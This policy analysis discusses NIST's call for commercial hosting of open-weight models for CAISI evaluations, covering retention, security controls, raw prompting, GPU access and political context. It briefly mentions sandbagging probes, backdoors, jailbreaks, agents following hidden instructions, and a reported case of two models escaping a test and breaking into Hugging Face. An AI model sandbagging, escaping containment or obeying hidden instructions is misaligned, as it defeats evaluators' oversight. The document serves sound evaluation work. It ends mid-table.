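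NIST is unlikely to have meant to ban billing records, since it would need them to check its bills. Even with its no-storage setting on, Together AI keeps token counts, model names and request times. Someone with these records could learn something about CAISI's work without seeing the text. For example, if CAISI tried all 30 jailbreaks on each of the 30 malicious cyber requests, and also sent each request without a jailbreak, the host would record 930 short requests to one model. A contract could solve this by defining inference data as the content of requests and answers, and limiting who may see the other records.

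### What three hosts offer

The published terms of Fireworks, Together AI and Amazon come close to NIST's rule for open-weight models, but each has a setting or exception that CAISI would have to watch:

| Host | Storage of prompts and answers | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | None by default for open models | Its Response API stores conversations for 30 days unless the user opts out |
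| Together AI | None by default for new customers | Files uploaded for batch jobs stay until the customer deletes them |
| Amazon | None if the customer selects that mode | Models that require storage become unavailable in that mode |

By default, Fireworks' Response API stores the whole conversation, including prompts, answers and tool calls. An evaluator who didn't change this setting could leave an entire test on the host's servers without seeing an error message. Batch jobs, in which a host processes a file of non-urgent requests, suit benchmarks well but could leave all the questions on the host's servers in one file.

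Amazon's approach is safer for an organization with many users. According to AWS's *Data retention*, an administrator can prevent users from choosing any mode that stores data. Amazon then rejects requests that would require storage.

Hosts can change their terms quickly, however. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to the model's developer, which earlier models had not required. Amazon now says it does not share this data with developers, although it still keeps the data for up to 30 days. Both policies concern a closed model, but the change is a good reason for CAISI to put the terms in its contract instead of relying on a host's website.

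CAISI can't tell from outside whether a host deletes data. It could plant a different invented fact in the questions it sends to each host and later check whether new models reproduce any of these facts. This would catch only leaks that reached training data, so CAISI would also need the right to inspect each host's systems.

### The controls NIST added in March

The security controls missing from the February version come from SP 800-171 Rev 3, NIST's standard for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) on systems outside the government. The standard, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), defines CUI as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect.

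The standard has 97 requirements, according to Summit 7's *7 Things to Know About SP 800-171 Revision 3*. They cover areas such as system access, audit records, staff screening, physical security and the response to break-ins. Rev 2 had 110, but Rev 3 is not much less demanding, because NIST combined some requirements and added others. NIST also left some values for organizations to set, and the hosting notice did not supply them.

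It is unclear how much of CAISI's work these controls would protect. They apply only to equipment that handles CUI or protects such equipment, and NIST did not say which test data counts as CUI. Private test questions might not qualify unless a law or policy requires their protection. If they don't qualify, the retention rule would apply to PortBench, but the 97 requirements would not.

The choice of standard is also slightly odd, because Ross and Pillitteri exclude systems that a company operates on an agency's behalf. Those systems fall under a separate federal security law, FISMA, and a service that a host ran specifically for CAISI might be one of them. NIST would need to settle this before asking for prices, since FISMA could require different controls and a different approval process.

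NIST made three more specific demands. The first was that the host had to use cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard. A module is the software or hardware that performs the encryption, and it is validated once an accredited laboratory has tested it and the government has accepted the results. A host that uses strong encryption in an untested module does not qualify.

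Staff and users also had to log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key. A fake website can trick someone into typing a password and a six-digit code, but a security key responds only to the real site's address. The Cyber AB (2026), a nonprofit that accredits assessors for a Defense Department security program, considers multi-factor authentication the most effective control against attacks like credential theft and phishing. These logins would not protect everything, because evaluation software normally connects to an API with a secret key, which a thief could use.

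Finally, all equipment, storage and processing had to be in the United States. NIST was right to name storage and processing separately, because some of Microsoft's hosting options, for example, keep stored data in the region the customer chose but may process data elsewhere. NIST did not say whether a host's engineers could connect to the American servers from abroad.

### Certifications NIST preferred

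NIST preferred hosts with three kinds of outside approval but required none of them. One was FedRAMP, the government program that reviews cloud services' security controls and approves the services for use by federal agencies. FedRAMP has several levels, and NIST did not say which it wanted.

SOC 2 Type 2 is an accountant's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. The company chooses which systems the report covers, so CAISI would have to check that they include the servers running its models.

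CMMC Level 2 is part of the Defense Department's program for checking contractors' security. It covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and the department decides whether a contractor may assess itself or needs an outside assessor, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. Those requirements come from Rev 2, but NIST asked for Rev 3, so a CMMC certificate would be good but incomplete evidence that a host met NIST's demand.

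The Defense Department has since put part of CMMC on hold, so hosts now have less reason to pay for a certificate. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported in July that the department would keep self-assessments but not require outside certification as planned. That requirement would have taken effect on 10 November, and officials feared it would drive companies out of defense work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

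Without an outside assessment, NIST might have to rely on a host's assessment of itself. The Cyber AB found that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside reviews that followed. It has a stake in outside assessment, but it plausibly explains the difference by saying that security staff may not want to report their own failures to their managers.

### Could small hosts comply?

Few companies have a CMMC Level 2 certificate. NSF, a certification company, reports that 431 had one in late October 2025, when the Defense Department expected about 80,000 organizations to need one. The Cyber AB put the number of certified companies at about 2,000 in August 2026, or 2.5% of the Defense Department's estimate. These are defense contractors of all kinds, and probably very few of them host AI models.

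The Cyber AB argues that small companies can meet the Rev 2 requirements. About 80% of the more than 110 firms that assess contractors are small businesses, and they have to meet the requirements themselves. But the organization also calls its own Microsoft government cloud service "extremely expensive", and it needed an outside security firm's help to comply.

A small host could reduce the cost by isolating the servers that handle CUI, as Ross and Pillitteri allow, and applying the controls only there. But NIST also demands capacity that grows quickly, and during a large evaluation the host could not move CAISI's requests to spare GPUs outside the protected area. A large company with many GPUs in a secure government region would have much less trouble, so the controls probably favor large hosts.

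### Classified work and the model's own behavior

A host that met every requirement still could not handle classified information, which the definition of CUI excludes. To compare a model's answers with classified details of a weapon, CAISI would need a system approved for classified information.

The controls also don't make the model itself trustworthy. A model on a secure server can still have a backdoor, and an agent running there can still follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

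An agent can also leak a test by searching for answers online. NIST describes agents in CAISI's evaluations that searched for answers to Cybench's hacking challenges. During a private test, such an agent might copy part of a question into a search engine, whose operator isn't bound by the host's promises. CAISI can prevent this by cutting the test environment off from the internet.

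## Raw prompting and direct access to GPUs

NIST's other two additions in March would give CAISI more control over the model. Raw prompting would let CAISI write the exact text a model reads. Direct GPU access would let it run the model with software of its choice, or run a different program instead.

### One question, with and without a template

Someone who asks a chat model for the boiling point of acetone sees only a question and an answer, but the model receives more text than that. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers reproduced the chat template of the Dream-7B models. With that template, the question would reach the model like this:

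| Text the model receives, in order | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens a system message | The template |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | The template |
| Markers that close the system message and open the user's turn | The template |
| "What is the boiling point of acetone?" | The user |
| Markers that close the user's turn and open the model's | The template |

The model then writes "About 56 degrees Celsius" and a marker that ends its turn. The software removes the marker and shows the user the answer.

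Chat models need this formatting because developers train them on conversations in a fixed format. That training starts from a base model, which has already been trained to continue text of every kind. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the resulting chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The markers indicate its place in the conversation. Even chat models trained from the same base model may use different markers.

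Templates can also insert much longer text. When a request includes tools, Z.ai's template for GLM-5.1 adds a section of instructions on how to call them. This template differs from the GLM-5 template by dozens of lines, according to Wen, in *[DON'T MERGE] compare GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 chat_template*.

With raw prompting, the host adds none of this. CAISI could send "The boiling point of acetone is" and let the model finish the sentence. It could also write the markers itself and change one part of the template at a time, which would help it find template errors on a host. It would then have to do some of the host's usual work, such as keeping or removing earlier reasoning, which a setting in the template for *GLM-5.3* otherwise controls.

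A tester who uses the template still has choices to make, such as how to present worked examples. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat templates*, this widely used testing program can present each example as an earlier exchange in which the model gave the right answer, or include the examples without splitting them into separate turns.

Raw prompting is particularly useful for base models, which have had no training on a chat format. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studied how far models shift their answers toward what someone else suggests. It tested base and chat-trained models both in plain text and inside a chat template. The tendency appeared in both formats, so the template did not cause it.

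The format did affect how firmly the models held their answers. The researchers measured firmness in logits, the raw scores that software converts into probabilities. A lead of one logit multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7. These are their results for two Llama 3.1 models, with the odds calculated from the leads:

| Model | Lead in plain text | Lead in the chat template |
|---|---|---|
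| Base model, 70 billion weights | 3.5 logits (33 to 1) | 2.1 logits (8 to 1) |
| Chat-trained model, 8 billion weights | 5.0 logits (148 to 1) | 5.9 logits (365 to 1) |

The small chat-trained model was firmer in both formats, but its advantage in odds was about ten times larger in the template than in plain text. A tester limited to the template would have greatly overestimated the difference in plain text.

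CAISI could use the same method to study censorship. If a developer published both its base model and its chat model, CAISI could check whether agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points was present before chat training.

### What "unfiltered" adds

NIST asked for "unfiltered API access" for raw prompting but did not define "unfiltered". The most natural reading is that the host must not block or change anything that passes between CAISI and the model.

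Even with the template removed, CAISI could end up testing the host's product rather than the model. A host could accept raw text and still use a separate program to block dangerous requests before they reached the model, or to withhold some of the answers. Such filtering would be a serious problem for long tasks. If a filter blocked 1% of messages at random, it would interrupt about 95% of runs of 300 messages, the limit CAISI sets on ExploitBench.

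Even without a filter, the model can still refuse requests because of its training.

### Bare metal and passthrough

NIST would accept "a bare-metal or passthrough configuration" for direct GPU access. It did not explain these terms, but both are common in cloud computing.

A bare-metal customer rents a whole physical server and installs an operating system on it, with none of the host's software running underneath. With passthrough, the customer gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the host's software runs on a physical server. The host assigns one or more physical GPUs to that virtual machine alone, and programs inside it can use them at nearly full speed.

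Passthrough lets the host divide a server among several customers and start or stop their virtual machines quickly. Bare metal gives the customer more control over the server, but the host has to clean all of it before renting it to someone else. The difference would be small for a model like GLM-5.2. It needs most of an eight-GPU server, so CAISI would probably rent all eight GPUs either way.

### What CAISI could do with the GPUs

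Direct access would let CAISI, rather than the host, choose the serving software and the number of bits per weight. CAISI already had this freedom when it tested GLM-5.2 on cloud-based H200, B200 and B300 GPUs.

CAISI could also read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Researchers use these to train probes, simple programs that look for a pattern. For example, they might record activations while a model reads true and false statements, then train a probe to tell the two apart. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that probes may help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. However, a probe can be wrong because it may have learned some other difference between the two sets of examples.

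An API is poorly suited to reading a model's activations, partly because of the amount of data. A model with 78 layers, like GLM-5.2, would generate about 0.9 megabytes of activations per token if each layer produced 6,000 numbers at two bytes each. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would produce about 94 gigabytes, which is much easier to analyze on the server than to send to the customer.

Fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for evaluating open-weight models, because people who download them can fine-tune them too. An evaluation of only the original release may miss what a model can do after further training on a particular kind of task.

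Training also needs far more memory than inference. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, which comes to roughly 12,000 gigabytes for GLM-5.2, or at least 11 H200 servers. Other methods use less memory by training only a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

NIST also wanted to be able to run "arbitrary workloads" that need GPUs. These could include the models CAISI uses to grade answers, its automated search for hijacking attacks, or a trusted copy of a model for checking a host.

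NIST did not say which of these uses it had in mind, or whether direct access was meant for testing model versions with their trained-in safeguards removed. CAISI tested no such versions in its evaluation of GLM-5.2.

### From a chat window to the weights

Researchers who study outside evaluations usually divide access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access is complete. This is how the types of access relate to those levels, using Charnock and colleagues' definitions:

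| Access | What the tester can do | A question it can answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Type messages into a finished product | What does an ordinary user get? | Black-box |
| API | Send thousands of requests and choose some settings | How often does the model solve this kind of task? | Black-box, or grey-box if the host provides token probabilities |
| Raw prompting | Write the exact text the model reads | Does a result depend on the chat template? | Same as for an API |
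| Full control of the weights | Run, inspect and retrain the model | What do its activations reveal, and what could it do after more training? | White-box |

Token probabilities can spare testers many repeated requests. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question, asking it ten times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, whereas the token probabilities show the 60% after one request. This works less well for models that reason before answering, since the probabilities then depend on the preceding reasoning.

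Much of the current debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. As *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) explains, the 2024 paper argues that evaluators with black-box access can try only a limited number of inputs and may misunderstand why a model gives a certain output. For example, a tester with black-box access can find a backdoor only by happening to enter its trigger, while one with the weights can also look for signs of it inside the model. Having the weights would therefore help CAISI look for backdoors in foreign models, but it would not guarantee finding them.

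For closed models, the main obstacle is the developer's fear of losing valuable secrets. Hurel and colleagues list model theft and the reconstruction of a model's capabilities among the risks of giving outsiders access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. This problem is largely absent for open-weight models because the developer has already published the weights. For white-box access to these models, CAISI needs enough GPUs and people who can use them.

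Even then, renting GPUs would not give CAISI some useful information, such as training data, internal documents and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, puts these in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access.

Papers also use the labels inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, but Brundage and colleagues put it in the outside-the-box category. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts without the model's weights. NIST avoided this confusion by naming the functions it wanted, and a contract should do the same.

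### Who refused: the model or the host?

Suppose CAISI sends its 30 malicious cyber requests to a host's ordinary service and gets 18 refusals. It then sends the same requests to the same weights, with the same template and settings but no filter, and gets six refusals. The filter probably accounts for most of the 12 additional refusals in the first test. CAISI should repeat the comparison several times, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

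The 18 refusals show how well the host's product resists misuse by its customers. The six are more relevant to someone who downloads the weights, though they still give only a lower bound on misuse. If CAISI could test only the filtered service, it might attribute the host's safeguards to the model.

The host's system message could be another cause, since it may include instructions to avoid certain subjects. CAISI could test this by adding the message to the unfiltered version. Charnock and colleagues note that the model's reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal from a real lack of ability.

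With a closed model, evaluators need the developer's help to make this comparison. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and "helpful-only" models, which have some guardrails removed.

Refusals can also lower capability scores, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how many results refusals affected. Readers could then distinguish a model that failed 30 tasks from one that failed 10 and refused 20.

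### Incapable or badly prompted?

A low score may also come from a prompt that doesn't suit the model. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), researchers had chat-trained models judge résumés, using raw prompts and then each model's own template. They measured the validity of the judgments, with higher scores being better:

| Model | Raw prompt | Chat template |
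|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.551 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.287 | 0.576 |

The template improved all three scores and reversed the order of the two weaker models. With only raw prompts, Gemma would have seemed the worst of the three.

The researchers also varied how the résumés presented the same qualifications and counted how often the models changed their decisions. Even with the template, the two Llama models did so about 29% of the time and Gemma 46%, up from 36% with raw prompts.

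*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found the opposite in mathematics. It tested six models on 200 questions each, with one worked example in the prompt, and every model did worse with its chat template. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so they don't show which format is better in general. CAISI would be wise to try both when a score is surprisingly low.

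Trying many prompts, like trying many hijacking attacks, risks a lucky result, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting the score on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. It suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions as a starting point, or about 40 to 59 of GPQA-Diamond's 198. At a score of 90%, using only those questions would raise the standard error from 2.1 percentage points to between 3.9 and 4.7.

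A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. When CAISI used its most effective public jailbreak on GLM-5.2, the model's answers to malicious cyber requests tended to contain less relevant detail than before. A vague answer to a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know more.

Token limits, like prompts, can reduce a model's performance. OpenAI cites a UK test of cyberattacks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI calls avoidable underperformance a "measurement failure" when evaluators are trying to find out what a model can do. The company benefits when evaluators get good results from its models, but the argument applies equally to its competitors' models.

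Further training could give CAISI more evidence about whether a low-scoring model lacks an ability. If the model's score rose sharply after it trained on a few examples of the answer format, it probably had most of the ability already. If the score rose only after training on thousands of solved problems, the model may have learned the skill from that training. If the score did not rise at all, the model would be more likely to lack the ability, though CAISI could not rule out that a different prompt or more training would have raised the score.

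## The case for renting hosting, premise by premise

NIST described the host it wanted but did not argue that CAISI should hire one. The following argument is a reconstruction, based on the notice and CAISI's reports:

1. The government should test open-weight models.
2. It should not rely on the developer's API for these tests.
3. A commercial host would serve it better than its own staff running servers.
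4. Companies can meet NIST's terms.

Someone could accept one premise and reject another. For example, they could agree that the government should test the published weights but prefer that its own engineers run them, as CAISI's engineers did for GLM-5.2.

### Should the government test open-weight models?

The government can test a model before or after its release. To test it before release, officials need the developer to share it, and they may hope to get problems fixed or the release delayed. Once the developer has published the weights, CAISI can download them like anyone else. In its notice, NIST asks hosts to support models after they "become available", so its plan depends only on testing after release.

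Most of the political dispute in 2026 was about testing before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, to help determine which were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access 30 days before release, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

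On 4 August, White House officials showed the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it defined a covered model as closed-source and stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also described the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

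The exemption soon looked less firm. Mitchell (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials had told the companies they might add open-weight models later. By 13 August, the White House was preparing to include open models that reached frontier-level capabilities, according to a WIRED report cited in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The administration seems to have been considering the change when it announced the exemption.

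The public could not check the outcome because the White House kept the framework secret. Officials had finalized it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the unanswered questions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test itself but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Open-source developers had particular reason to complain. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left them out of the preview.

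The White House accord of 29 September mainly concerns how AI companies are run, whether or not they publish their models' weights. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six signatories listed in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) are all American. They include Meta and Nvidia, which release open-weight models, but none of the Chinese developers whose models CAISI has evaluated.

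The exemption did not stop CAISI from testing open-weight models after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, six weeks after the meeting. The framework would have been little use for Chinese models anyway, because it depends on developers wanting the US government's approval. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", as quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

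If the framework came to cover open-weight models, NIST's notice would poorly describe the hosting those models needed. A host would have to protect the unreleased weights, since a thief could publish them before the developer had fixed any problems. NIST asked hosts to protect CAISI's test data but did not mention secret weights.

### The case for testing and the case for open release

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued for scrutiny in a joint report on 20 November. They found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for tasks such as customer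 assistance, programming and taking inventory.

The committees compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. The government later spent billions of dollars to remove it. This comparison supports early testing, but it probably overstates how hard a mistake would be to fix. A company can often replace a model by loading different weights and checking that its software still works, which is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. Switching would be harder for a company that had spent months training the model further on its own data.

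A more serious objection is that testing after release comes too late. In June, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two of its strongest models offline, according to an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). No such order could recall GLM-5.3. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

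The results can still be useful to people other than the developer. Companies can use them to choose a model, and security teams can learn what attackers without access to the best closed models can now do. Axios reported that the administration has considered an official advisory against using Chinese models, restrictions on American access to them, and liability for companies that host them. A good test would also help the administration decide whether any of these measures is worth the drawbacks.

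This reasoning predates the current dispute. In a report on models with widely available weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government collect better evidence about such models and standardize testing where reasonable.

The House committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently from other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, running the usual benchmarks more often would not help much. CAISI would need to examine a model's activations or train it further, so it would have to rent direct access to GPUs rather than a hosted API.

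Supporters of open release argue that the benefits are large and that a ban would be the wrong response to the risks. On 24 July, 32 companies and industry organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a joint statement, which Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarizes. They said open weights increase competition, let organizations control their own data and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the text of the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they also cited the importance of open-source software to the US military and federal agencies.

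The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control published weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But CAISI's evaluations would fit one of their arguments for open weights, which was that many teams can look for weaknesses and fix them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has supported both government testing and open release. In May, it backed CAISI's agreements to test closed models. Its representative Aaron Cooper said CAISI had the right expertise for the work, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In December, the group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits to many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

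Developers disagree more about what should happen before release. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory tests and would let the government block the deployment of high-risk models. Google proposes an independent body to verify voluntary audits under federal oversight, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a legal safe harbor for American developers who publish their weights, because Chinese models have become the default for many users.

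Testing after release avoids much of this disagreement because it doesn't delay the release or require anything from the developer. Supporters of open release might still worry about how the government would use the results. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If CAISI evaluated only Chinese models, its results could become advertising for American ones. CAISI could reduce this problem by running the same tests on new American open-weight models and publishing the results in the same form. A hosting service with a large selection of models would make that easier.

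### Should CAISI avoid the developer's API?

CAISI has good reasons to avoid the developer's API for its main results. The developer could train on the questions, or recognize CAISI's account and serve it a more cautious or more capable version than other customers get. Even an honest developer may update the model during an evaluation, so the first and last tasks test different versions. A downloaded copy stays the same, and CAISI can run it again a year later to check a surprising result.

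On the other hand, only testing through the developer's API shows how the developer's own product behaves, including any filters or instructions added to the published weights. Someone who wants to know how safe Z.ai's service is for customers would learn more by testing it directly.

It is less clear that most American users get these models from the developer rather than from another host or their own servers. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. That ranking combines requests to many hosts, so it does not show how much traffic reached the developers. CAISI would need figures on actual use before calling any one version typical.

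CAISI could do most of its testing on the weights and run a smaller test through the API. The smaller test would not have to reveal any private questions, because all nine capability benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 report except PortBench are public. To test refusals, CAISI could write new requests for the API and keep its 30 private cyber requests for models running on trusted servers. If the API refused many more of the new requests than the downloaded model did, CAISI could report how much protection the developer's service adds.

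Until a model's weights are released, CAISI can only test it through a service that the developer controls or approves, as with Kimi K3. If the model seems dangerous, early results may be worth having even if CAISI has to leave out its private tests. Once the weights are available, CAISI could repeat the public tests and check whether the scores agree.

### Would a host do better than CAISI's own staff?

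CAISI has shown that it can evaluate open-weight models without a hosted API. For its July report, it ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on what it called "CAISI's own cloud-based servers" and sent no requests to outside hosts.

This does not show whether NIST had bought the service described in the notice. NIST could have had a contract that CAISI did not use for that report. The contractor could also have supplied the servers, since NIST asked in the revised notice for direct GPU access as well as an API. CAISI did not say who owned the hardware, but "cloud-based" suggests that it ran the models itself on a cloud company's machines.

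NIST therefore had at least three options, not two:

| | Hosted API | Rented GPUs that CAISI runs | Servers the government owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for CAISI's staff | Check that the host runs each model correctly | Set up each model | Set up each model and maintain the hardware |
| Payment | Usually per token | Usually per hour, busy or idle | Mostly in advance |
| Choice of version and settings | Whatever the host supports | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |
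| Who could read the test questions | The host | The cloud company, with more difficulty | Government staff |
| Main dependence | The host's selection and terms | The supply of GPUs | Hardware that becomes outdated |

The cheapest option depends on how busy CAISI can keep the hardware. The earlier 50-step agent task, in which the model writes 50,000 tokens, costs about 93 cents with GLM-5.3 at the developer's token prices. If CAISI instead rented a server with eight GPUs at an example price of $4 per GPU per hour, it would pay $32 per hour. Real prices vary with the type of GPU and the length of the contract.

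If the server runs 20 tasks at once, each at half of GLM-5.3's typical speed of 115 tokens per second, it finishes about 83 tasks per hour. These are the costs per task, ignoring the time that tools take to respond:

| How CAISI pays | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Per token | $0.93 |
| Rented server, always busy | $0.39 |
| Rented server, busy a quarter of the time | $1.55 |
| Owned server, used 18 days a year | $3.84 |

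The last figure assumes a price of $550,000, about what NIST paid for each of its four Nvidia servers in August, and a working life of four years. It leaves out electricity and maintenance. It also assumes that the server is no faster than the rented one, though newer hardware probably would be. Even so, the government would have trouble justifying a server for CAISI alone if it sat idle for 95% of the year. Sharing it with other parts of NIST could make it much cheaper per task.

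Renting GPUs by the hour can be cheaper than a hosted API for a large evaluation of one model, because CAISI can keep the server busy and then stop renting it. The hosted API is cheaper when CAISI has only a few tasks or its work is spread out. In this example, the two cost the same when the server is busy about 42% of the time.

Staff time could easily cost more than either. Suppose CAISI tests six models a year, an engineer needs two weeks to set up each one, and the engineer costs the government $200,000 a year. Setup would then cost about $46,000 a year. A hosted API would save only part of this, because someone would still have to check the host against a trusted copy of the model. If that took a week per model, CAISI would save about $23,000 a year. The more important saving may be the six weeks of an expert's time, which CAISI could spend on new tests.

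A host with many models would be most useful when CAISI introduces a new benchmark. CAISI uses results from 35 models to calculate its combined scores, and it would want to run the new benchmark on at least some of the older ones. With a hosted API, an analyst could run the same tasks on a dozen open-weight models by changing the model's name in each request. On its own servers, CAISI would have to load each model in turn and find settings that worked.

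Control favors CAISI's own staff, who can keep an old version of the software and investigate a strange result without asking anyone.

Dependence on a host also carries a political risk. In 2025, the administration considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, Axios reported. If the administration revived the idea, many hosts might stop offering the models CAISI most needs to test. CAISI would then want either an exemption or staff who could run the models in-house, so it would be a mistake to let those skills disappear after hiring a host.

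CAISI could use a hosted API for broad comparisons across many models, and GPUs under its own control for private tests, modified models and detailed investigations. The March notice asked for both kinds of service, so its wording is easier to defend than the general claim that a commercial host is better than CAISI's own staff.

### What hosts could gain from CAISI's tests

Hosts earn money from the models CAISI would pay them to run, and that business has grown quickly. According to Gillin, open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through a Vercel service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Other parts of the market may differ, but a host with many customers for GLM-5.3 has a reason to want the model to do well.

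A host could give CAISI's requests special treatment, such as running them on its best hardware. That would do little harm to a test of the weights, because CAISI wants to see what the model can do when it runs properly. It would mislead readers only if they took the result to describe the host's ordinary service. Secretly filtering dangerous answers would be a bigger problem. CAISI could look for it by comparing the host's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

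Some hosts also develop models, which gives them a different conflict of interest. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft and Google DeepMind had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Microsoft and Google also host open-weight models, so if CAISI ran PortBench on a model hosted by one of them, it would show its private questions to a company it also tests. Avoiding Z.ai's API protects the questions from Z.ai but not from the host. NIST's ban on retention would reduce the risk, though CAISI could not easily check that a host obeyed it.

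Staff at the host who could see CAISI's requests and the model's answers might also be able to estimate an evaluation's results before publication, and that information could be valuable. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI's report gives its market value as $65 billion in mid-July. If news of an evaluation moved the share price by 2%, Z.ai's value would change by $1.3 billion. A contract should forbid the host's staff from sharing or trading on this information and limit how many of them can see it.

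Even if CAISI ran the models itself, it would still rely on companies with a stake in the results. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in September for nearly $13 billion, according to Gillin. Nvidia also makes the GPUs and is a leading American developer of open-weight models. CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 using evidence from OpenRouter, which Stripe bought in August for $7.5 billion.

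These sources can fail for other reasons too. Mitchell describes how two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face in July. CAISI can detect weights altered on a download site if it can get checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, directly from the developer. This is simpler than checking a hosted API, where CAISI sees only the answers.

### Can companies meet the terms together?

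Most of NIST's requirements look achievable individually. Commercial hosts sell API access and rent GPUs, and several offer not to store prompts or answers from open-weight models. NIST has not published the companies' responses, so their websites and product descriptions are the best available evidence, but these cannot show whether any company would accept all the terms in one contract.

Several requirements conflict when a host has to meet them at the same time:

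| Requirements | Why they conflict | A possible solution |
|---|---|---|
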